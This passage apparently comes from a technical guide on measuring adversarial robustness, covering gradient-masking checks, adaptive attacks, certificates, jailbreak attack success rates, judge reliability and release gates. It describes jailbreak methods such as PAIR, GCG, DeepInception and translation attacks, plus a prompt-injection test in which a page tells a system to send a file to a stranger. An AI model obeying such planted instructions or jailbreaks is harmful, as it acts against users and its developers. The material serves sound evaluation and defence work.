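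*Auto-ART* proposes a screening score that makes it about 30 times faster to find which models are worth a full test. The score's ranking of ten models had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with AutoAttack's, so the two rankings agreed on the order of about 41 of the 45 pairs. The paper describes these models as the top ten on RobustBench, but at least five ranked 12th or lower, and it lists one at 64.58% that the leaderboard puts at 60.73%. The correlation needs to be checked on a correct list before developers rely on the score.

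### Checks for gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model look robust because its gradients don't give the attack a useful direction. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

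They also list five signs of masking, which researchers have turned into checks. The table gives the reasoning behind each check and the results from *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021), whose model passed them all.

| Check | Reasoning | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| More steps should not weaken an attack | A many-step attack can do anything a one-step attack can | 76.8% after one step, 44.8% after 40 |
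| A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one | An attacker with full knowledge can use every black-box method too | 70.1% with images attacked on another network, 44.8% with direct access |
| An unlimited ε should give full success | The attacker could replace the whole picture | 0% |
| A larger ε should give more success | Every change permitted at a small ε is also permitted at a larger one | 44.8%, 26.6%, 14.7% and 8.1% at ε = 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |
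| Random guesses should not succeed where the gradient search failed | A search that uses the gradient should be better than guessing | No successes among 100,000 random points per image |

A simple attack is enough for the check with unlimited ε. Once ε reaches half the full colour range, the attacker can turn every test image into the same plain grey square. The model must then give them all the same answer, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. If an attack with an ε that large still leaves 40% accuracy, the attack is faulty.

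Evaluators increase the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling. More steps can weaken an attack, however, if the program returns the last point it reached instead of the best one. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that robust accuracy levelled off between 500 and 1,000 steps, and cites this as evidence of a sound evaluation. Levelling off is necessary but not sufficient, because PGD with a fixed step size often levels off well short of the highest loss, as Croce and Hein found.

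Square Attack makes the black-box check more demanding than adversarial images made on another network do, because those images may transfer badly. In Croce and Hein's results, k-winners-take-all failed the check because Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.4%, below the 32.3% left by the best gradient attack. RobustBench later recorded 7.4% accuracy after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD.

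A small failure calls for a stronger attack, but it doesn't mean all the robustness is false. Square Attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 88.6%, two points lower than the best gradient attack did, but the network still resisted most attacks.

Passing all five checks doesn't rule out masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network and warn that the five signs don't cover every case. Athalye and colleagues gave the same warning when they proposed the signs. *Auto-ART* reports that an automatic check found 11 of 12 known cases of masking, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as about 62%.

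### Adaptive attacks on the complete system

To design an adaptive attack, a tester first asks why standard attacks fail against a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues identified three common reasons and a way around each.

Some defences contain a step with no usable gradient. Suppose a program cleans up each image with a function $g$ before passing it to the classifier $f$, and $g$ has no gradient. Because a cleaned image looks much like the original, $g(x)\approx x$, the attacker can run the whole system normally but treat $g$ as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient:

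$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(x)}$$

Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation. RobustBench used it with APGD to obtain its lower figures for MeanSparse.

Other defences make random changes to the input, so the gradient from one run is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein averaged over 20 runs at each step, and their adapted AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all nine tests on randomised defences. A third group passes the input through a long chain of calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. The attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables to avoid the chain.

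A simpler approach that sometimes works is to attack part of a system and test the resulting images on the whole. One RobustBench entry, which adds a block to an existing robust network, has 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 64.20% when the test also included images created by attacking the original network. Evaluators should therefore attack the parts of a system separately in this way.

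Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The developer may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and queries can't reveal it. New random numbers for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Adaptive testing has no natural stopping point, because a single attack that the testers didn't try could still defeat the defense. A report that adaptive attacks failed is therefore more informative if it describes which attacks the testers tried and why they expected them to work.

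### Certificates

Attacks may miss a damaging perturbation, and a program may fail to find a certificate (a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the answer) for an input that is in fact safe, so for any set of test images

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

Many certification programs calculate the range of values that each part of the network can take. If the correct class's lowest possible lead over the others is above zero, the answer can't change. The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose the lead is $0.3+u-v$, where the internal values $u$ and $v$ each lie between −0.2 and 0.2. If $u$ and $v$ are always equal, they cancel and the lead is always 0.3. A program that treats them separately calculates a lowest lead of −0.1 and can't certify the image.

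The gap between the upper bound on robust accuracy from attacks and the lower bound from proofs can be small. RobustBench lists a five-layer network trained to be easy to certify. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, its accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack, and its certified accuracy is 32.24%. The network misclassified 6,736 images, with or without an attack, and was proven robust on 3,224, which leaves 40 undecided. On MNIST, another network trained for certification scored 93.96% under AutoAttack and had a certified accuracy of 93.32%.

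Training for certification can reduce accuracy severely, and a developer who needs a guarantee may have to accept that loss. The five-layer network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the leading network. The leading network is very likely more robust too, but the leaderboard gives only an upper bound of 73.71% on its accuracy under attack. Like a measured score, a certificate applies only to the stated threat model, so a proof for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value doesn't cover a sticker or a rotated image.

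### Testing language models

Fixed prompt sets are good for comparing versions of a language model because every version gets the same prompts. An automated adaptive attacker usually finds more failures than a fixed set does, because it can revise a prompt based on the model's reply and try again, but its results depend on how many attempts it gets. Human red teams, people who try to make a system misbehave, can think of approaches that nobody has programmed, but they are slow and vary in skill.

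Replaying prompts that worked on another model isn't an adaptive attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* found that such prompts often overfit the model used to create them, so a low success rate may mean the prompts transfer badly. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published language-model defences they tested, including many whose developers had reported almost no successful attacks.

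A pilot evaluation by NIST (2025) tested three applications with fixed prompts, human red teams and ordinary users. One planned journeys, another discussed television series without spoilers, and the third planned meals. The table averages scores across the five questions that human annotators answered at every stage, with 10 the highest risk.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red team | Ordinary users |
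|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Television guide | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Meal planner | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

Fixed prompts made the travel planner look much safer than the red team's tests did, and the meal planner much less safe. Each application had only three to eight fixed prompts. Several of the meal planner's prompts were about allergies and other dietary restrictions, which may explain its high score. The scores don't show which application is safest, because each did a different task.

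NIST's overall score for each application is the highest (worst) of its three stage scores, which also include users' opinions. As in AutoAttack, a good result at one stage can't offset a bad one at another. NIST also counts it as a failure if an application withholds information it is allowed to give, so an application can't pass by refusing every request.

Instructions hidden in documents or web pages need a separate test, because the user's request is harmless. The tester plants an instruction in a page, for example to send a file to a stranger, and asks the system to summarise the page. The test should record whether the system obeys the planted instruction and whether it still produces the summary. It should also give the system the same tools and permissions it will have in use, since a model without file access can't send a file.

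### Reporting attack tests in system cards

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. So that readers can interpret an attack result, the card should specify who or what carried out the attack, whether the attacker could adapt to refusals, how many attempts were allowed for each goal, and which safeguards were on.

Testing a model with its safeguards measures something different from testing it without them. Suppose attacks succeed against the bare model 20% of the time, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful replies. Multiplying 20% by the 5% that the filter misses gives a success rate of 1% for the complete system. But an adaptive attacker would look for prompts that get past both the model and the filter, so the true rate could be much higher. The developer has to attack the two together to measure it.

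### Test sets that are public or used in training

A public test set becomes less informative over time. Developers may train on it, deliberately or because their web data contains copies, and may use scores on it to choose between models. Suppose attacks succeed on 30% of new prompts, but half of the public set was in the training data and the model has learned to refuse all of those prompts. The attack success rate measured on the public set is then 15%, half the rate on new prompts.

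Developers can check for overfitting to the test prompts by writing new prompts with the same goals and similar difficulty. A much higher attack success rate on the new prompts suggests that the model has adapted to the old ones or was chosen because it did well on them. Developers can also keep some prompts private and replace any they have used to make decisions.

Adaptive attacks are less affected because they create new inputs for every model, but developers still become familiar with the attack methods. As Carlini and colleagues point out, standard attacks have been tuned against existing defences, and they may work poorly against a new one. A developer who keeps changing a defence until AutoAttack fails may have found only a weakness in AutoAttack, so the final adaptive test should come from people who had no part in designing the defence.

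## How much attack results on language models vary

The attack success rate (ASR) of a language model depends on the model, but also on which harmful requests the testers chose, how many attempts they allowed, how they judged the replies, and chance. Any of these can move the rate by more than the difference the testers want to measure. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an average success rate of 96.0% for one attack with one judge and 2.7% with another. (A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.)

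### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying attack success probability, just as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate of survival among future patients. This probability depends on the three parts of their threat model: the success criterion, the distribution of goals (the range of harmful requests) and the attacker's conditions. It also depends on the aggregation rule, which turns several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure.

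The same replies can give very different attack success rates, depending on the aggregation rule. Suppose a tester tries three disguises once each on ten harmful requests. Disguise A works on requests 1 to 4, B on requests 4 to 6, and C on requests 7 and 8.

| Rule | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Count every attempt separately | 9 of 30 attempts | 30% |
| Use the best single disguise for all requests | 4 of 10 requests | 40% |
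| Count a request if any disguise works | 8 of 10 requests | 80% |

Some papers use "Top-1" for the 40% figure and others use it for the 80% figure. The 40% figure is also likely too high for new requests, because the tester picked disguise A after seeing how it did on these ten requests.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful if they estimate quantities that are sensible to compare, in practice usually the same quantity, and if each rate measures its quantity validly.

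A 2023 comparison did not meet the first condition. Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older attack, GCG, on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. But their attack collected 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 generation settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG collected only one reply per request. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

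Chouldechova and colleagues took 49 replies to each request under every setting to separate the effect of the settings from that of extra attempts. The chance that a single reply succeeded stayed at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. More randomness gave many requests a small chance of success where they previously had almost none, and 49 attempts were enough for those small chances to produce successes.

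Repeating an unaltered request can therefore work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Unaltered requests had an ASR of 83% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 50 replies per request at a temperature of 2.0. In an earlier study of 17 attacks on the same model, the best had an ASR of 88% with about 50 attempts, and most were below 60%. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two experiments used different judges. Still, a new attack should at least beat unaltered requests with the same number of attempts.

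The test requests can also make a measurement invalid. The same earlier study counted a request for tips on using adult dating apps as "harmful". Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that answering its ten requests about political activity would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. A high ASR on these requests mostly shows that the model answers legitimate questions.

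### Repeated attempts

For independent attempts with the same probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 90$, this is about 60%, so an attack that has a 99% chance of failing on each attempt can still have an ASR of 60% when it is allowed 90 attempts.

Attack attempts are rarely independent. Adaptive attacks use earlier refusals to adjust later attempts, which can raise the chance of success each time. Failures can also share a cause. For example, if a filter blocks every version of a phrase, further attempts with that phrase add almost nothing to the overall chance of success.

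Requests also differ in difficulty, so the formula doesn't work on an average success rate. Suppose the average success rate for one attempt is 1%. If every request has a 1% chance, about 60% of requests will succeed within 90 attempts. If one request in ten has a 10% chance and the rest have none, only about 10% of requests will succeed. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these cases.

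Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the differences between requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over probabilities from 0 to 1. They make $n$ attempts at each request, fit the curve to the numbers of successes, and predict the ASR for a larger number of attempts $N$:

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

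The parameter $\alpha$ comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests have a success probability close to zero. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 and 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts each. Each tenfold increase in attempts then halves the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, so the predicted ASR after 1,000 attempts is about 80%.

The test of the Beta method covered 159 requests, three attacks, two target models and two judges. The method's predictions from 100 attempts missed the measured attack success rate (ASR) at 1,000 attempts by 1.7 percentage points on average and 6.1 at worst. The simpler method, which estimates $p$ for each request and puts it into $1-(1-p)^N$, had an average error of 12.0 points. It gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of ever succeeding, although many such requests eventually do. For one attack on Llama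 3.1 8B, the measured rate was 88.0%, while the Beta method predicted 88.9% and the simpler method predicted 65.4%.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks better. On GPT-4.1 mini, randomly changing letters and capitals was less successful than a trained attack model when each had one attempt per request, but more successful when each had 15.

These predictions are for how often the judge reports success, including its false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will report a success for 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Feng and colleagues compared their predictions with verdicts from the same judges, so the small prediction errors don't show that the reported success rates were right.

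### Changing the judge or the budget

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with 50 harmful requests per model. They used three judges:

- Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list.
- A classifier trained on human preferences gives each reply a risk score and counts scores above 0.5.
- A language model, Qwen3 30B, follows the published scoring instructions of StrongREJECT. It checks whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is from 1 to 5.

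If $s$ and $c$ are those two ratings, the StrongREJECT score is $(s+c-2)/8$, or zero for a refusal. A reply rated 3 and 3 scores 0.5 and doesn't count as a success, while one rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and does. The table gives average ASRs over the three target models.

| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
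| PAIR (another model revises the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (added characters found by gradient search) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (prompts found by genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive wording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples placed before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

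The translation attack ranks first under keyword matching but last under the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these replies as successes because they contain no refusal, but they don't help the attacker.

No judge is consistently stricter than the others. The classifier counted far more successes than the model judge for translation, but none for DeepInception. The judges also assessed different selections of replies. When an attack produced several replies, keyword matching counted a success if any one of them lacked a refusal, while the classifier assessed only the reply chosen by a separate scoring model. This may explain some of the differences in the table.

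The model judge, Qwen3 30B, isn't a reliable standard for the others either, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't check it against independent human labels. It also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first under its own judging. This could be a coincidence, but using a judge that had no part in the attack would rule out the judge's role as a cause.

In a further experiment on Vicuna, changing the number of attempts allowed reversed the ranking of two attacks, even though the same model judged the results. DeepInception was originally allowed one reply per request and reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 32%. Rewriting was allowed five separate searches of up to five rounds each and reached 64%. Nguyen and colleagues then gave DeepInception five replies and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds. DeepInception's ASR rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to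 16%.

The gaps of 32 points in one direction and 50 in the other are too large for the choice of 50 requests to explain. But the researchers ran each version only once, and they changed both the number of replies and the structure of the rewriting search. A search with one starting point explores fewer kinds of prompt, so the number of replies may not be the main reason for the fall.

DeepInception's result is also consistent with some requests being harder than others. If every request had a 32% chance of success, five independent attempts would give an ASR of 85%, higher than the 66% observed. With only 50 requests, chance could explain part of that difference.

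Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the 50 requests without any attack, 100 times each. In the main test, which used one reply per request, none of the judges had found a success. With 100 replies per request, the ASR was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the model judge, and one researcher who read the replies informally estimated it at about 42%. Some replies that passed keyword matching were incoherent text containing words from the request, but the manual estimate still suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse again. The models tested are small and mostly old, so the rates don't describe current systems.

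### Judges that change their verdicts

A language model used as a judge may call the same reply harmful once and harmless the next time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured this inconsistency with four attacks, five target models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and two judges from Meta's Llama Guard family. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave a verdict of "harmful" every time, and they varied the number of verdicts they required.

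Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 tested combinations of attack, model and judge. For PAIR, for example, it fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge's temperature at zero, requiring ten verdicts gave the same ASR as requiring one, so the fall came from randomness in the judge rather than changes in the target model's replies.

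Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1.0 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 15 to 54 points. The ASR fell most for Crescendo, an attack spread over several turns of conversation, from 86% to 32% when ten harmful verdicts were required. These falls are reported in the paper's results section, but its introduction describes single-verdict rates as inflated by up to 54 points.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates attack success, but the drop alone doesn't show this, because a random judge can make errors in both directions. If a judge recognises a truly harmful reply 90% of the time, a single verdict misses it 10% of the time, but a rule that requires ten independent verdicts to be unanimous misses it 65% of the time. The drop of 12 to 24 points measures how often the judge's verdicts on the same reply differ. Testers need human labels to find out which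 verdicts are correct.

A temperature of zero removes most of this randomness, but not always all. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. Replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Testers who use a commercial model as a judge should therefore save its verdicts and judge a sample of replies again to see how many verdicts change.

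The evidence on random seeds is weaker. In most combinations, the ASR varied by at most 20 points between seeds, but for one attack with the larger judge it varied by 50 points. These results come from ten prompts, so one changed outcome moves the ASR by 10 points. The appendix, however, calculates confidence intervals as if there were 1,000 prompts and five seeds, or 5,000 results. At an ASR of 50%, that gives a margin of about 1.4 points, compared with about 13 points for ten prompts and five seeds. Even the wider margin is too narrow, because five runs on one prompt give less information than runs on five different prompts. There is therefore little support for the paper's advice that comparisons of attacks need not report the attack seed.

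### When rankings are stable

Monteuuis and colleagues found that the order of the attacks stayed the same, with PAIR ahead of TAP (a similar attack that searches several branches of prompts) and TAP ahead of Best-of-N (which tries many random alterations). Nguyen and colleagues found reversals in the order, but the results are compatible because the two experiments changed different things.

Requiring more verdicts from one judge makes it harder for every attack to succeed. If all the rates fall by 12 to 24 points, attacks whose rates started far apart will stay in the same order. Both Llama Guard judges also come from the same developer and do the same kind of classification, so they probably share many of their errors. Nguyen and colleagues changed the definition of success from the absence of refusal phrases to a specific and convincing answer. This change barely affects the success rate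 of an attack that produces direct answers, but it sharply lowers the rate of one that produces translations. In the other reversal, they gave one attack more attempts and the other fewer.

Monteuuis and colleagues report this stability only for the number of verdicts, the target model's temperature and the seed, not for the judge's temperature. Falls that range from 15 to 54 points could easily reorder two attacks with similar starting rates. A ranking is therefore most credible when every attack has the same budget and judge, and the order stays the same with a very different judge.

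### Errors that more runs don't remove

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Let $\alpha$ now be the true success probability for one attempt, TPR the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of unsuccessful ones that it wrongly flags. The expected ASR is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. For the first model, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the expected ASR is 46%. For the second, those rates are 90% and 30%, and the expected ASR is 60%. The comparison is unfair even though the judge is equally accurate on both models, because it misses more successes on the first and miscounts more failures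 on the second.

If testers know both error rates, they can reverse the formula:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This gives 50% for both models in the example. To estimate the error rates, people need to label a sample of replies for each model and attack, including replies the judge considered harmless. When the two rates are close, the denominator is near zero, and a small mistake in either rate makes the corrected figure useless. For attacks with several attempts per request, the testers also need error rates for the whole process of choosing and judging replies.

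More data doesn't remove this kind of error. Suppose the true rate is 50% and the judge's expected ASR is 60%. With 50 requests, the margin of error is about 14 points, so an interval around 60% still includes the true rate. With 5,000 requests, the interval narrows to about 59% to 61% and excludes it.

Published results suggest that the choice of judge can change a study's conclusions. In one set of tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the order of the two models.

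Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from four models under five attacks. An automatic judge had already flagged all of these replies as harmful. The human raters considered 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about four in five of the flags were wrong by their standard. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also says that there were more replies at the harmless end of the scale.)

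They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half harmful and half harmless. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as both 53% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Moving the threshold for a harmful verdict didn't help much. The judges may do better on ordinary replies, because the filter had removed most of the clear refusals, but they did badly on the replies that an attack report is most likely to count as successes.

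Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because they made many of the same mistakes. For some requests, nearly all the judges agreed but were usually wrong. When Schwinn and colleagues selected replies that all the other judges had misjudged, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time.

False alarms favour attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N can try up to 10,000 altered versions of a request and counts as successful if just one reply is flagged. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. For example, an attack with an ASR of 90% and a precision of 20% would have a corrected ASR of 18%, while one with an ASR of 50% and a precision of 60% would have a corrected ASR of 30%. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest.

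This correction is rough because it doesn't add back successes that the judge missed, and it is too severe when a request produced several flagged replies. If each of five flagged replies independently has a 20% chance of being truly harmful, there is a 67% chance that at least one is. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

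They also propose testing only on the 41 requests that judges assess most reliably, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. They chose those requests using the same accuracy scores, so the gain may be smaller on new data. Dropping the difficult requests also changes the mix of goals, so the resulting ASR may be a poor measure of subtle harms such as propaganda.

Some disagreement between human raters and judges comes from their different success criteria. The raters assessed whether the model was willing to comply, and counted instructions as harmful even if they wouldn't work. A judge that requires accurate instructions would disagree with the raters about such cases even if it applied its own criterion correctly.

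### Confidence intervals for attack results

According to the model judge used by Nguyen and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 18% of 50 requests to Llama 2 and 34% of 50 requests to Vicuna. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18\times0.82}{50}+\frac{0.34\times0.66}{50}}\approx0.086$$

The difference of 16 percentage points has a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) from about −1 to 33, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a very large one. Halving the width of the interval would take about 200 requests per model.

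However, the two models received the same 50 requests, so the results are paired, and the interval for the difference should be calculated from the requests on which the outcomes differed. Nine requests worked on Llama 2 and 17 on Vicuna. If all 9 that worked on Llama 2 also worked on Vicuna, only 8 outcomes differ, all in the same direction, and the interval narrows to about 6 to 26 points. If no request worked on both, 26 outcomes differ and the interval widens to about −3 to 35 points. The published totals don't show which case is closer to the truth, so testers should publish the outcome for each request.

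These intervals are likely too narrow because they treat the 50 requests as independent draws from a wider range of goals. Three of them are about breaking into government databases, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others.

A measured attack success rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3%, the value of $p$ for which $(1-p)^{100}=0.05$. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to lower the bound to 0.1%.

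When Llama 2 gave one reply to each of 50 unaltered requests, the model judge found no successes, which gives an upper bound of about 6% on the success rate for one attempt. With 100 replies per request, the same judge found at least one success for half of the requests. A low success rate per attempt would explain both results.

### Which measurements to repeat

Repeating the attack on the same requests reduces only some of the variance. If there are $n$ requests and $m$ independent runs on each, the standard error of the average success rate for one attempt is

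$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the requests' true success rates and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs on one request. Suppose half of the requests succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%. With 50 requests and one run, the standard error is about 7.1 percentage points. Ten runs reduce it only to 5.8 points, while ten times as many requests reduce it to 2.2.

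Repeated runs are still useful when the attack involves a random search, because one lucky start can affect its results on many requests. The tester then has to repeat the whole attack, including the search. The 100 replies per request in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment came from a single run, so they don't show how much the final ASR would change in another.

A tester with a fixed budget should usually spread attempts over more requests to estimate an average, and make more attempts at each request to estimate the risk from a persistent attacker. The tester should also spend some of the budget on human labels, because extra requests and runs won't correct the judge's errors.

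### Settings that a result must state

Besides the number of attempts and the safeguards in use, a report needs these details for someone else to interpret or repeat an attack result:

- the success criterion, with examples of borderline replies and the score that counts as a success
- the requests, how the testers selected them, and the range of harmful goals they represent
- the exact version of the target model, its system instructions, temperature and other generation settings
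- the attacker's access, the version of the attack, and any other models it used
- the number of separate searches and the rule for stopping
- the aggregation rule, including how the testers chose a reply when there were several
- the judge's version, instructions and temperature, the number of verdicts required, and whether the same judge guided the attack
- the judge's error rates against human labels, separately for each target model and attack
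- the ASR for unaltered requests with the same number of attempts
- the number of requests and complete runs, a confidence interval, and the outcome for every request.

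## Deciding whether to accept a model

An acceptance gate is a set of conditions that a model must meet before a developer releases it or replaces an older model with it. The conditions must be fixed before testing because people who already know the results can favour the measures on which their preferred model did well. A gate also needs a named person who decides, and rules for missing or conflicting results.

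### Setting the limits

Suppose a bank wants to update its app, which uses an image classifier to read photographed cheques and a chatbot to answer customers' questions. Before accepting the update, the bank might require it to meet conditions such as these, in which the figures are invented.

| Measure | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 10,000 unaltered cheques | At most 1 point below the current classifier |
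| Robust accuracy | AutoAttack with ε = 8/255 | At least 55%, and at most 2 points below the current classifier |
| Worst group | Robust accuracy for each age group of customers | At least 45% in every group |
| Variation across seeds | Robust accuracy of five training runs | At least 52% in every run |
| ASR | 500 attacks on the chatbot, each with its own goal and up to ten attempts | At most 8%, and at most 2 points above the current chatbot |

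Except for the seeds, the bank applies each limit to the unfavourable end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. A classifier that scored 56% under attack on 1,000 cheques would fail the 55% limit, because the lower end of its interval is about 53.4%.

Robust accuracy and ASR each have an absolute limit as well as an allowance relative to the current model, because small losses could add up with the allowance alone. For example, if five updates each raised the chatbot's ASR by 2 points, the ASR would go from 4% to 14%.

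The allowance should depend on the harm it permits. If criminals make 10,000 serious attempts a month, an increase of 2 percentage points in their success rate means 200 more successes. The bank might tolerate that for attacks that make the chatbot rude, but not for attacks that reveal account details, so it may need separate limits for the two.

Who decides matters because a team that has spent months on a model usually wants to release it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the agency's framework for managing AI risks, makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about deployment risks. It also calls for assessments by outsiders or by internal experts who weren't front-line developers. The bank could let its head of risk decide whether to accept the model and have a separate team run the tests and keep the test data.

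### Missing and conflicting results

The safest rule is to treat a missing result as a failure to meet the condition. Otherwise a team could improve a model's chances of acceptance by leaving the hardest test unfinished. The bank can still leave out a measure it considers impractical, but it should decide this before testing and record why. NIST's *Measure*, part of the framework's Playbook of suggested actions, similarly advises organisations to document any risks they won't measure and justify leaving them out. If a system's risks are too difficult to map, NIST suggests considering a "no-go" decision.

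When two attacks within the threat model give different figures for robust accuracy, the lower figure counts. The acceptance decision for Pan's collapsed network that looked robust under PGD-10 should therefore use its AutoAttack score of 7.5%.

This rule doesn't work when two judges disagree about a chatbot's replies, because the higher ASR may come from false alarms. The bank should choose one judge for the gate in advance and use human labels to settle disputed cases. It also has to retest its current chatbot with the same judge and number of attempts, since an old score may reflect different settings.

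The bank requires a candidate to meet all five conditions, because averaging them would let a gain in clean accuracy hide a loss of robustness. This also keeps the risk of a wrong acceptance low. A candidate whose true ASR exceeds the limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing the ASR test, so its chance of meeting all five conditions is no higher.

Requiring a model to meet every condition makes it more likely that a good model will be rejected. If a good model has an 80% chance of meeting each of five independent conditions, it has only a 33% chance of meeting them all. Raising that to 80% requires about a 96% chance of meeting each condition, which takes larger tests.

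### Showing that a candidate isn't worse

The current chatbot fails on 20 of 500 attacks (4.0%), and the candidate fails on 28 of 500 (5.6%). The measured difference is 1.6 percentage points, which is within the allowance of 2. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.35 points.

This difference isn't statistically significant. If the two chatbots were equally resistant, a gap of 1.6 points or more in either direction would still occur about 24% of the time. It's tempting to conclude that the candidate is no worse, but the bank needs evidence that any worsening is smaller than 2 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound is

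$$1.6+1.645\times1.35\approx3.8\text{ points}$$

The data are compatible with a worsening almost twice as large as the bank allows, but also with one within the limit, so they don't show whether the candidate is acceptable.

Researchers call this comparison a non-inferiority test and use it in drug trials to check that a new treatment isn't much worse than an established one. It requires evidence that the candidate isn't much worse. If the rule were instead to accept any candidate that wasn't significantly worse, small tests would make acceptance easier because they can miss real differences. For example, with 50 attacks per chatbot, the difference between 2 failures (4%) and 5 failures (10%) wouldn't be significant.

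The required number of tests depends on the allowance, the failure rate and the chance of passing that the bank wants a good candidate to have. If both chatbots truly fail 5% of the time, an 80% chance of passing requires

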